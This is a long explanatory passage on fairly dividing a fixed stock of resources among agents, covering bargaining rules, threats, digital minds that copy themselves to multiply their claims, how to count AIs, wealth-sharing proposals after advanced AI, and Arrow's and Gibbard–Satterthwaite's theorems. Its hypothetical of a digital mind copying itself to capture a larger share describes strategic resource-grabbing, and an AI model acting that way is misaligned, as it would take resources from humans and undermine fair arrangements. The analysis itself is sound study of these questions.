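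Suppose Ben and Cal own 50 units each and don't mind each other's temples. Ben could instead spend his units on something that is useless to him but lowers Cal's utility by 3 per unit. Ben's utility would then be 0 and Cal's would be 50 − 150 = −100. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash rule gives Ben all 100 units, because Cal gains so much just from Ben not carrying out the threat. If the disagreement point instead assumes that each uses his units for his own purposes, they keep 50 each.

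Rewarding threats would give every agent a reason to acquire the means to make them. Some threats would fail, through bluff or miscalculation, and their makers might carry them out. Even a few carried-out threats could undo the gains from compromise if harm takes fewer resources to produce than benefit, or matters more. Suppose a unit used for deliberate harm is 100 times as bad for Cal as a unit used for his own goal is good. If one unit in 100 goes to carrying out threats and he gets all the rest, his total is 99 − 100 = −1. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

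It can be hard to tell a threat from a sincere preference. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such incentives are unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that encouraged bad behaviour. Forethought is less confident about threats in general. It doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

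A decision-maker who controls the whole stock can do more than a court, since it can refuse to supply units for a harmful use in the first place. That power would be dangerous if it were too broad. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. Under a narrower rule, the decision-maker would refuse only uses that the agent would no longer want if nobody else minded them, such as threats and sadism. This rule would allow Ben's temples.

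## Copies, new minds and the number of claimants

Every rule for dividing resources needs a list of the agents who have a claim. Agents can exploit the rule by adding others to that list, even if the decision-maker refuses to reward threats. Humans can add to it only slowly, by having children, but a computer could copy a digital mind in minutes.

Shulman and Bostrom's worry about a basic income applies to any fund that pays an equal amount per head. Suppose a fund pays eight billion people $40,000 a year each, and a digital mind also qualifies. If that mind and its copies double in number every day, they outnumber humans after 33 days, and the payment has fallen to about $19,000. Ten days later it is $36. A budget a thousand times larger would delay the fall to $36 by only ten days. In practice a shortage of hardware would slow the copying, but copying could continue until the payment no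 longer covered the cost of running another mind, which is probably far below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, since the money that buys a human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

### Ten Cals

Suppose Cal is a digital mind who copies himself, without using any resources, until there are ten Cals. The copies may share one goal, such as filling the galaxy with temples, so that each unit used for it serves all ten. Or each may want units for his own use, so that a unit given to one Cal does nothing for the other nine. The table shows how many of the 100 units Ben gets.

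| Rule | One Cal | Ten Cals with a shared goal | Ten Cals who each want their own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Range-normalised sum | any share up to 99 | 0 | any share up to 99 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 49.75 | 49.75 | 9.1 |
| Leximin | 90 | 90 | 49.5 |

When the ten Cals share a goal, the Nash product includes their utility ten times. If Ben gets b units and the goal gets c, the product is proportional to b × c^10. Ana takes one unit, and the product is largest when Ben gets 9 of the other 99 and the goal gets 90. Under range normalisation, a unit for the goal adds 0.01 for each Cal, or 0.1 in total, while a unit for Ben adds 0.01, so the Cals' goal gets all 99. If there were more than 100 Cals, their goal would get Ana's unit too.

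When the ten Cals share a goal, the copies make no difference under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because the units that bring one Cal to a given fraction of his best outcome bring all ten there. They also make no difference under leximin, because nine units for the goal give every Cal a utility of 90. When each Cal wants his own units, each needs a separate allocation under both rules, so Ben's share falls.

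The Nash rule rewards Cal for copying himself if the copies share his goal, because the units devoted to that goal rise from 49.5 to 90. If he wants units only for himself, he has no reason to make copies, since his own share would fall from 49.5 to 9. Ben could respond by copying himself as well. If both sides made equal numbers of copies, they would return to an even split, minus whatever resources the copying had used.

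One condition that rules this out is that nobody already present should gain when newcomers arrive and the amount to divide stays the same. A second Cal with the same goal is enough to make the Nash rule violate it, because the first Cal's goal then gets 66 units while Ben drops to 33. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* adds a condition of this kind to familiar ones such as efficiency and scale invariance, and *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2010) uses it to derive the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. But that rule protects Ben only if the decision-maker knows what the copies want. Otherwise, ten Cals with a shared goal could each claim to want units for himself, collect about 91 units in total, and pool them.

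Counting each copy separately may be right even when the copies share a goal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If all ten Cals enjoy watching the temples go up, ten minds benefit, just as a park benefits each of its visitors. If Cal instead wants the temples to exist whether or not anyone enjoys them, it is much less clear why ten minds wanting a temple should make it ten times as important.

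The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing humans. A super-beneficiary is a single being, but rapid copying produces many beings with ordinary claims. The difference matters to anyone who compares claims one at a time, because no single copy need have a stronger claim than Ben. A utilitarian adds the claims up and reaches the same result either way.

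### Remedies and the test of equal status

Any remedy has to treat digital minds fairly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two principles for this. Under the first, beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the second, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, at least to keep their welfare systems solvent. A similar restriction on digital minds would be based on how fast they can reproduce, and would not imply that they matter less.

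One remedy is to fix each lineage's share. Cal and his copies would split his 49.5 units, so ten Cals would get 4.95 each, and Ben would keep his 49.5. Bostrom and colleagues describe a version for votes, in which anyone who creates a new voter splits their voting power with it. This removes the incentive to multiply for political gain. The rule formally satisfies the two principles if it also covers biological children, but two parents and their three children would then share two votes. The tenth Cal can also complain that he gets a tenth of what Ben gets because of a decision made before he existed.

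A deposit protects the new mind better. Before creating one, the creator would have to set aside enough to guarantee it an adequate life. If that takes five units, Cal could make at most eight copies and still have five units for himself. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some creation without a deposit, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. With a fixed stock of matter and energy, economic growth presumably has to stop eventually, and this allowance would shrink to nothing. A deposit requirement applies equally to minds of every substrate and origin, but only the rich could reproduce. It also doesn't stop them from gaining votes by creating voters, or from enlarging their side in a later division, unless the new minds give up any further claim.

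Quotas and other direct limits on reproduction would control the number of new minds regardless of what those minds could claim. For humans, such limits would violate a liberty that many people consider basic. The garden-waste example suggests that this liberty depends partly on how slowly humans reproduce, so a quota can pass the test if it depends on the speed of reproduction, but not if it applies only to digital minds, however slowly they reproduce. Bostrom and Shulman think that enforcement would also require society to monitor private computers, because anyone could secretly create minds on them. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else.

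The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving faster minds more votes. If ten copies each run at a tenth of Cal's speed, they share one vote, so making slow copies gains no votes. But a mind that could afford to run a thousand times faster would get a thousand votes. Bostrom and colleagues object that this favours the wealthy and those whose jobs happen to require speed. It also fits poorly with the principle about substrate, since a human brain and a faster computer running the same mind would get very different numbers of votes. A defender can answer that the faster mind lives through more subjective time in each calendar year. That is a reason to give it more of a resource that sustains experience, but a weak reason to give it more political power.

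Denying digital minds any vote would keep human voters in control, but it fails the test if some of those minds are equivalent to human ones. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's, who must obey laws and norms but has no say in them and cannot own property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people at least the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power. The decision-maker could grant every copy a right to keep what it owns without drawing on the fund, because that right doesn't entitle a copy to a new share of the stock.

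The two principles have critics. Bostrom and Shulman note that the philosopher Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, as with pets and babies, so two beings with identical minds might differ in status. Shelly Kagan holds that a being's status can depend on what it could easily have been, which might make origins somewhat relevant.

### Groups that count as many

The number of claimants can grow without any new minds being created. For example, a company with 10,000 employees could ask to count as 10,000 agents instead of one. If the same things would happen to the resources under either description, it is hard to see why the description should change the division.

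It often does under the Nash rule. Ten Cals who each want their own units get 90 between them if they bargain separately, but only 49.5 if they form a union that bargains as one agent. Harsanyi noticed that joining forces can weaken a group, and Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, show that it always weakens the group when nothing can be gained without everyone's agreement. They attribute this to the members merging several "rights to talk" into one.

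Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, restores those rights by making a group's chance of proposing a deal proportional to its size. In one of his examples, two players who each get 1.135 on their own get 1.125 each if they join forces under a standard rule, but 1.167 each under his. But members who contribute nothing can then add to a group's power. Suppose two people must agree on how to split a prize, and each can expect half. If one of them recruits a partner who contributes nothing, the formula gives the pair two thirds.

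AI systems are already hard to count. One language model can hold conversations with millions of users at once, across many data centres. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of these processes belong to the same mind. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews several candidates for the unit that might matter morally, including the model, the character it plays and the single running instance. If the unit is the model, there is one claimant, but if it is the instance, there could be millions, many lasting only minutes.

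Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat counting as a problem of legal liability and propose counting AIs by their goals. They imagine identical twins nobody can tell apart. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing the wrong one deters nobody, so the law has to treat them as two agents. It has to treat them as one if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants. Under this rule, ten Cals with a shared goal would count as one claimant to the 100 units, while ten who each want units for themselves would count as ten.

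Since nobody can read goals directly, Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans own and AI systems run, with each company holding its own property. The systems that control a company's assets would want to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each company should come to act as a single agent. This arrangement might expose the ten Cals who lied about wanting separate units, because they would readily share an account. But the process takes time, and someone must first decide how much property each company starts with.

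### What gives an agent standing

Counting claimants also requires a test of who can have a claim. Many philosophers use sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This test includes infants and animals but excludes rocks, because nothing that happens to a rock is bad for it. However, there is no agreed method for detecting sentience in a machine, and a designer could train a system to act as if it suffered.

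Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base standing on agency instead. They follow Rawls's view that people are equal members of society because they have two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that a machine could in principle have both without feeling anything, though they think no current system does. They also object that a sentience test would make the state judge people's inner lives, and that ranking minds by degrees of sentience would create a caste system. Under their view, a machine that only wanted more units and had no sense of fair terms would not qualify, so Ben and Cal would qualify only if there were more to their characters than their utility functions describe. Critics will say that the view neglects suffering, because a pig can be in agony without any conception of justice,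 and Rawls's account leaves animals out.

Two other tests are contribution and power. Claims based on either are harder to inflate by copying, because ten Cals sharing one computer can produce or threaten no more than one Cal using all of it. However, anyone who can neither contribute nor threaten gets nothing under these tests. Tests based on sentience or agency count individuals, so they need separate protection against copying.

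The case for counting power is again that the strong have to accept the rules. Rawls thought that justice arises among people of roughly similar strength who need each other's cooperation, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions will hold between humans and artificial persons. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, suggests that moral norms grow out of a process in which the powerful have more say. He argues that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when one elite faction seeks popular support against another, and that powerful people who care about the weak can help them directly. Neither possibility guarantees that the weak will be protected.

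### Beings who do not yet exist

The stock could also support minds that do not yet exist. On a person-affecting view, morality concerns how well things go for particular people, so there is no duty to create anyone. On a total view, the aim is to maximize total well-being, including the well-being of new lives.

Suppose three people share 100 units, and anyone with x units has a well-being of log x, so a life with one unit is neither good nor bad. On a person-affecting view, each of the three should get 33⅓ units, for a well-being of about 3.5 each and 10.5 in total. On the total view, it would be best to have 37 people with 2.7 units each. This raises total well-being to 36.8, but the well-being of the original three falls to about 1 each.

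Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict person-affecting view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people reject. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Under asymmetric versions, there is no duty to create happy lives but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. Some asymmetric versions still require enough happy lives to offset any future misery, which could take a large part of the stock.

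The person-affecting view protects existing people only until someone creates the new minds, because those minds then count as existing people with their own claims. Someone who wants more of the stock for a cause could therefore create the cause's beneficiaries first and argue about shares afterwards, unless a deposit or quota is already in force.

The two views conflict less over where and when to use resources. Bostrom and Shulman observe that on total views, a good life counts the same wherever and whenever it is lived, so whatever influence these views receive could mostly go towards distant galaxies in the far future. Existing people could keep what is close by. This arrangement suits people like Ana but not Ben, who already exists and wants the distant galaxies as well.

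## Reserving a small share for goals that are easily satisfied

Ana needs only one unit, so a decision-maker could set it aside before dividing the rest, and Ben and Cal would together lose at most 1 per cent of the stock. The reserved share can be much smaller when the stock is larger. One star for each of eight billion people, for example, is less than a ten-billionth of 10^20 stars. Reserving Ana's unit first ensures that she gets it whichever rule divides the rest. Some rules, such as Nash's, would give it to her anyway, but others, such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, would not.

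### Epsilon-magnanimity

Bostrom and colleagues call this policy "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It would meet a wide range of satiable goals once doing so took only a tiny fraction of total resources. These goals could include a basic income for everyone, community projects, ethical ideals and help for wild animals.

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a planner cares mostly about what consumers want and only a little about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, the saving matters less, until even a slight concern for animals justifies discouraging the practice. If the planner cared nothing for animals, that point would never come. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, avoiding complete indifference matters more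 than raising the average level of altruism. If 0.1 per cent of a country's output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1 per cent would matter far more than raising it from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

They offer three reasons for the policy. Many people alive today have modest goals that go unmet only because resources are scarce, so they would prefer a future of this kind. The policy is also prudent for anyone unsure which values are right, since small concessions to several moral views take very little from the favoured one. And people who want to be generous, or at least not "a complete jerk", have a reason to make sure it happens.

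Whether moral uncertainty supports reserving a small share depends on how one handles the uncertainty. Bostrom and colleagues have in mind something like a "moral parliament", where delegates for each moral view bargain over what to do, and delegates for views with modest goals could easily win a small share. But someone who maximises expected value across the views may give everything to the view on which the most is at stake. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some methods would spend all resources on super-beneficiaries even if this was probably not the best use of them, though they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

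Two further arguments for sharing the benefits do not rely on generosity. Superintelligent AI would expose everyone to risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it, so Bostrom and colleagues think fairness entitles her to some of the benefits. They also point out that nobody yet knows who will control the technology. Most people would therefore gain from agreeing to insure each other, because they would prefer a certain modest fortune to a small chance of a vast one. Ben would not gain from such an agreement, because additional resources never become less valuable to him.

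### The growth behind a $40,000 income

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Paying the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion a year, so total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times world output in 2017, depending on whether one adjusts for differences in local prices. In 2017, 5 per cent of output would have paid each person only about $530.

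Growth of this size takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about 210 years. Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines reach human-level intelligence. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. After six more doublings, the same income would take up 0.08 per cent of output, provided the population had not grown.

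### Sharing with super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same idea to digital minds that gain far more from resources than humans do. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get everything.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

A utilitarian who counts total well-being would find C about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, C may also be at least 90 per cent as good as A, because advanced technology would create astronomical wealth. A human who rates C at 90 per cent would be equally happy with C for certain or a gamble that gives a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of B.

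They do not specify a utility function, and the result depends heavily on which one describes human goals. Suppose there are 10^20 stars and eight billion humans equally share whatever humanity gets. Each person gets 12.5 billion stars under A and 1.25 million under C.

| A human's utility | What x measures | Value of C as a percentage of A |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | stars | 100 |
| x/(1+x) | stars | over 99.9999 |
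| log(1+x) | multiples of a person's present energy use | 88 |
| log(1+x) | stars | 60 |
| √x | either | 1 |
| x | either | 0.01 |

The third row is based on the assumption that every star is like the sun, which gives off about 10^23 times as much energy as an average person now uses. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore about right for people with logarithmic utility if their gains start to shrink at roughly present living standards. It is too low for people whose utility has a ceiling they can easily reach. But astronomical wealth does not strengthen the argument in the last two rows, because the percentages there stay the same however large the stock is.

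These differences determine who would accept the compromise. Suppose the alternative to C is a contest that either side is equally likely to win outright. The utilitarian prefers C, since 99.99 is more than the expected 50 from the contest, and so does a human with either logarithmic function. A human with utility √x or x would prefer the contest.

A utilitarian might also object that the reserved 0.01 per cent is 10^16 stars, which by Bostrom's estimate could support 10^31 human lives. But someone whose goal is linear in resources should give up those stars if doing so reduces the risk of losing everything by more than one in 10,000.

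### Goals that do not fit

Bostrom and colleagues limit the policy to satiable goals that have a little support, face no direct opposition and compete with other goals only for resources. Many goals fail at least one of these tests. A person who wants every distant galaxy left untouched has a satiable goal, but satisfying it would take almost the whole stock. Goals that each need few resources can also add up, since 10,000 of them at 0.01 per cent each would leave nothing for anyone else. Ben would object to Cal building even one temple, however few resources it took.

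Some people want to have more than others do. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If two rivals each want more than the other, they cannot both be satisfied, however many resources there are.

A preference for creating people causes a different problem. Ana needs only one unit, but someone who thinks it is good to create satisfied people could use all 100 units to support 100 people like her. The humans' share under policy C would also run out if they used it to create as many people as possible. Reserving a fixed amount for each person therefore works only if something also limits how many people can claim it.

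The policy works best when one side wants only what is nearby. In another of Forethought's examples, people with fairly ordinary moral views build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to total utilitarians.

None of this helps divide the remaining 99 units between Ben and Cal. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a future in which a tiny amount of redistribution lets even the poor "live like kings" while a few immortal trillionaires control most of the reachable universe for ever. The essay suggests that this "may feel weird and bad" even if nobody is in need. If everyone else is like Ana, someone who cares only about how well off people are has little reason to object. A better objection is that such concentrated ownership would give a few people power over everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues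 therefore want everyone to keep some guaranteed power as well as some wealth. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

### Whether people stay easy to satisfy

Forethought doubts that people's goals would remain modest once they were rich. It represents someone with both selfish and altruistic aims by the utility function

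U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on a cause, and each addition to x brings a smaller gain than the last. A poor person of this kind spends everything on themselves. Once a further unit of comfort is worth less to them than a further unit for the cause, all additional resources go to the cause, and from then on they want more as insatiably as Ben does.

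Wealth could also bring out selfish goals that have no limit. Some people might want to collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves or create thousands of blissful copies of themselves. Forethought adds that more people might come to believe that value grows in proportion to resources after reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI.

The evidence from today's rich is inconclusive. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5 per cent return, which suggests that great wealth does not automatically make people altruistic. However, billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Forethought puts giving at perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. The figures also don't show that billionaires are satisfied, since many keep accumulating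 wealth. Their behaviour is a poor guide to what people would do with vastly greater resources, such as a million stars.

### When to strike the bargain

If people's goals change as they grow richer, the timing of an agreement can matter as much as the rule. Suppose Ana's first unit is worth 100 to her because she spends it on herself, and each further unit is worth 1 because she would spend it on restoring forests. She shares 100 units with Ben alone under the Nash rule, and Ben's utility is still x.

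If they bargain before either has anything, Ana gets one unit and Ben gets 99. A second unit would raise her utility from 100 to 101, a gain of 1 per cent, but it would lower Ben's by slightly more than 1 per cent. If Ana already owns one unit before they bargain, only the forests are at stake for her, so she and Ben split the other 99 units equally and she ends up with 50.5.

An early bargain therefore favours people whose goals are already linear, while a late one favours people who have come to want more. Forethought sees one advantage in acting early, which is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people may accept a procedure that they would reject once they knew how it affected them. But an early bargain would hold Ana to the priorities she had when she was poor.

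One way to reduce this conflict is to guarantee everyone a fixed amount now and leave the rest undivided until people have had time to reflect. The guarantee should specify a quantity of resources, because a promise to satisfy whatever goals people later develop could use up the whole stock. Leaving the rest undivided requires stopping anyone from taking it in the meantime. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect that inequality will probably keep rising in a fully automated economy and that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will end up "controlling all the galaxies", and they see no obvious solution.

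### Whether the promise would last

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but harder to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. An agent that promises 0.01 per cent of resources gives up little by keeping its promise, so even a small penalty would deter it from breaking it. But if nothing enforces the promise, an agent with a linear goal has as much reason to take the last 0.01 per cent as any other 0.01 per cent.

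People now have some protection because society needs their labour. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI capable of replacing workers would weaken society's incentives to care about people and further entrench those who already hold power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all human work.) Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that the taxes that now fund governments may also become irrelevant, one after another, as AI systems produce, and then also use, more of the economy's output.

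In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that this pessimism may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not highly valued, especially the elderly. Each rich person keeps paying taxes partly because other rich people support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. This arrangement could in principle last after AGI, but only if the people or systems that owned the machines kept cooperating.

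Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold humans' share. They compare this to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. This might keep humans' share secure, but it requires designing minds to consent to an arrangement that gives humans special privileges. Most people would object if parents could fix their children's political loyalties so precisely.

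### Proposals for sharing wealth after advanced AI

Trammell and Ho rank current proposals by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that would generate most income. The ranking helps distinguish three kinds of promise. A floor guarantees a minimum standard of living, a proportional stake grows with the economy, and a share of control gives people some power to defend what they have.

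| Proposal | Floor | Proportional stake | Share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | only while donors choose to give | no | no |
| Basic income of a fixed amount | yes | no | only through elections |
| Basic income set as a percentage of output | only if output is large enough | yes, in income | only through elections |
| Free basic services, such as food and housing | yes | no | only through elections |
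| Sovereign wealth fund, which owns assets for the public | only if the returns are large enough | yes | yes, through the state |
| Basic capital, which gives each person their own assets | only if the returns are large enough | yes | yes, if the shares carry votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | only if the returns are large enough | yes | yes, direct control of machines |

A fixed basic income and one set as a share of output can differ greatly. If the economy grew another 64-fold after reaching the size that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, the fixed income would still be $40,000, while 5 per cent of output would pay everyone $2.56 million. That difference would matter to Ben but hardly at all to Ana.

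Kill switches, the most extreme proposal, would let people shut down or destroy the equipment they owned, much as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho mainly use the idea to illustrate what direct control could look like, and they warn that doing it badly would carry immense risks. They also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy it with a basic income. One answer is that people might save too little because they trust the payments to continue. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone from domination by the richest, so people who think only of their own security would buy less capital than society needs them to own. For someone like Ana, a share of control is mainly useful as insurance for the floor.

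The companies' plans are closer to philanthropy and wealth funds than to a guaranteed floor. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations or pay "specific populations" directly. Since Anthropic would wholly own the fund, it counts as philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's terms, even though its size depends on the company's growth. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. At that price, 5 per cent is worth $75 billion, or a single payment of about $9 for each person on Earth.

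OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the US government 1 to 5 per cent of its equity to start a public wealth fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). This would give citizens a proportional stake. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reviewed the two companies' ideas in October, when neither had settled how its plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

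Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 goes much further. It would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies through a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). An initial dividend of 5 per cent would pay everyone in the United States about $1,000 a year. The bill would also give the public some control through an independent commission that could block company decisions that harmed the public. It is also meant to fund housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the dividend is far too little to live on, and would become an adequate floor only if the companies grew enormously.

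OpenAI's proposal and the Sanders bill would both pay Americans but give nothing to the girl in Azerbaijan, who bears some of the risk.

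## Impossibility theorems and what escapes them

Suppose Ben and Cal divide 100 identical units between them. Each always wants more units, so their goals are directly opposed, but neither cares what the other gets. The simple rule of giving them 50 each passes every test. It is efficient because one can gain only if the other loses. It is envy-free and meets the equal-division guarantee. It is also strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its goals, because the rule ignores what they report.

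Impossibility theorems apply to this case only under further assumptions. Sen's liberal paradox requires agents who care about what others do, and the contradictions of unbounded utility require lotteries with no largest prize. Other theorems require agents who might rank the possible uses of the stock in any order, a second kind of resource, or goals that a larger share can set back before a still larger one helps again.

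### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal must put the whole stock to a single use, and each now cares about which use it is.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | telescopes | parks | computers |
| Ben | parks | computers | telescopes |
| Cal | computers | telescopes | parks |

Ana and Cal prefer telescopes to parks, Ana and Ben prefer parks to computers, and Ben and Cal prefer computers to telescopes. Whichever use they choose, two of the three would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow later asked whether any procedure could avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

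1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever the agents' rankings are.
2. Social ordering: the result ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose preferences always prevail.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.

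Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five if there are more than two options.

If a procedure treats all agents and all uses alike, independence means it can compare two uses only by counting how many agents prefer each. With the rankings in the table, putting the use preferred by a two-to-one majority ahead would produce a cycle, and putting it behind would produce the same cycle in reverse, so the procedure must treat a two-to-one split as a tie.

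Now suppose Ben changes his ranking to telescopes first, computers second and parks third, and Cal changes his to parks first, telescopes second and computers third. Telescopes tie with parks, and parks tie with computers, so telescopes must tie with computers. But all three agents prefer telescopes to computers. Arrow's result is stronger because it also covers procedures that favour some agents over others.

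Arrow's theorem depends on agents being free to rank the options in any order. Arrow pointed out that a procedure for selfish people need not handle unselfish preferences. With one resource and insatiable, selfish agents, the decision-maker knows every ranking in advance, since each agent wants more. Ranking allocations by the smallest share, then the next smallest, meets the other four conditions. Majority voting still fails because it can produce a cycle. If Ben, Cal and Dee vote on how to divide 100 units, 50–50–0 loses to 60–0–40, which loses to 0–45–55, which loses to 50–50–0.

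Another restriction helps when the agents decide only how much of the stock to spend on a common project. Suppose Ana wants to spend 10 units, Ben 40 and Cal 70, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their own choice in either direction. A majority then prefers 40 to any other amount. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that preferences of this kind, which economists call single-peaked, never produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd.

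The independence condition is also hard to defend for fair division. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how each ranks this allocation against one with their baskets swapped. A procedure that favours envy-free allocations must therefore use rankings of a third allocation when comparing two, which independence forbids. Fleurbaey would weaken the condition so that the procedure can also use information about which other options each agent finds exactly as good as the two being compared. Some procedures meet this weaker condition along with Arrow's other four.

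### What comparisons of utility make possible

Arrow gave his procedures only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen showed in 1970 that replacing the rankings with utility numbers does not remove the impossibility if nobody can compare the numbers of different agents. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give a version in which the social ranking must stay the same when the zero and unit of each agent's scale are changed separately. Together with Arrow's other conditions, this requirement again makes one agent a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about well-being the most promising escape.

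If the decision-maker can compare agents' gains but not their levels of utility, two mild conditions, weak Pareto and equal treatment of the agents, require ranking options by total utility. Suppose one option gives Ben a utility of 30 and Cal 70, and another gives them 50 each. Because levels can't be compared, we can subtract 30 from Ben's utility under both options and 50 from Cal's without affecting the ranking. The first option then gives Ben 0 and Cal 20, and the second gives Ben 20 and Cal 0. These differ only in who gets which amount, so a procedure that treats the agents equally must rank them equally. The same steps show that any two options with equal totals are equally good.

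If levels are comparable as well, more rules become available. A further condition, separability, requires that agents who are equally well off under both options have no influence on the choice between them. D’Aspremont and Gevers show that, with at least three agents, the only rules that satisfy separability and a few weaker conditions are weighted sums, leximin and a mirror image of leximin that favours the best-off. If only levels are comparable, weighted sums are ruled out, and adding a minimal concern for equality leaves only leximin. These results exclude most prioritarian formulas because those formulas also need a meaningful zero.

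Agents could instead grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, and the decision-maker could rank options by their median grade. This method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, but it works only if the agents mean much the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. A shared set of grades is therefore a rough way of comparing levels between agents.

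### When lying pays

A decision-maker who needs only one allocation doesn't need a complete ranking (Demuynck 2026, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*). But choosing a single allocation is still difficult if agents can lie. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every rule for choosing one outcome from the agents' rankings has at least one of three defects: one agent can dictate the outcome, only two outcomes are possible, or some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting (reference article, *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*).

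Such a lie can change the winner under the Borda count. With four options, each agent gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, two to its third and one to its last. Suppose Ana ranks telescopes first and parks second, while Ben and Cal both rank parks first and telescopes second. Parks win by 11 points to 10. If Ana falsely ranks parks last, they get 9 points and telescopes win. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed the method for honest people.

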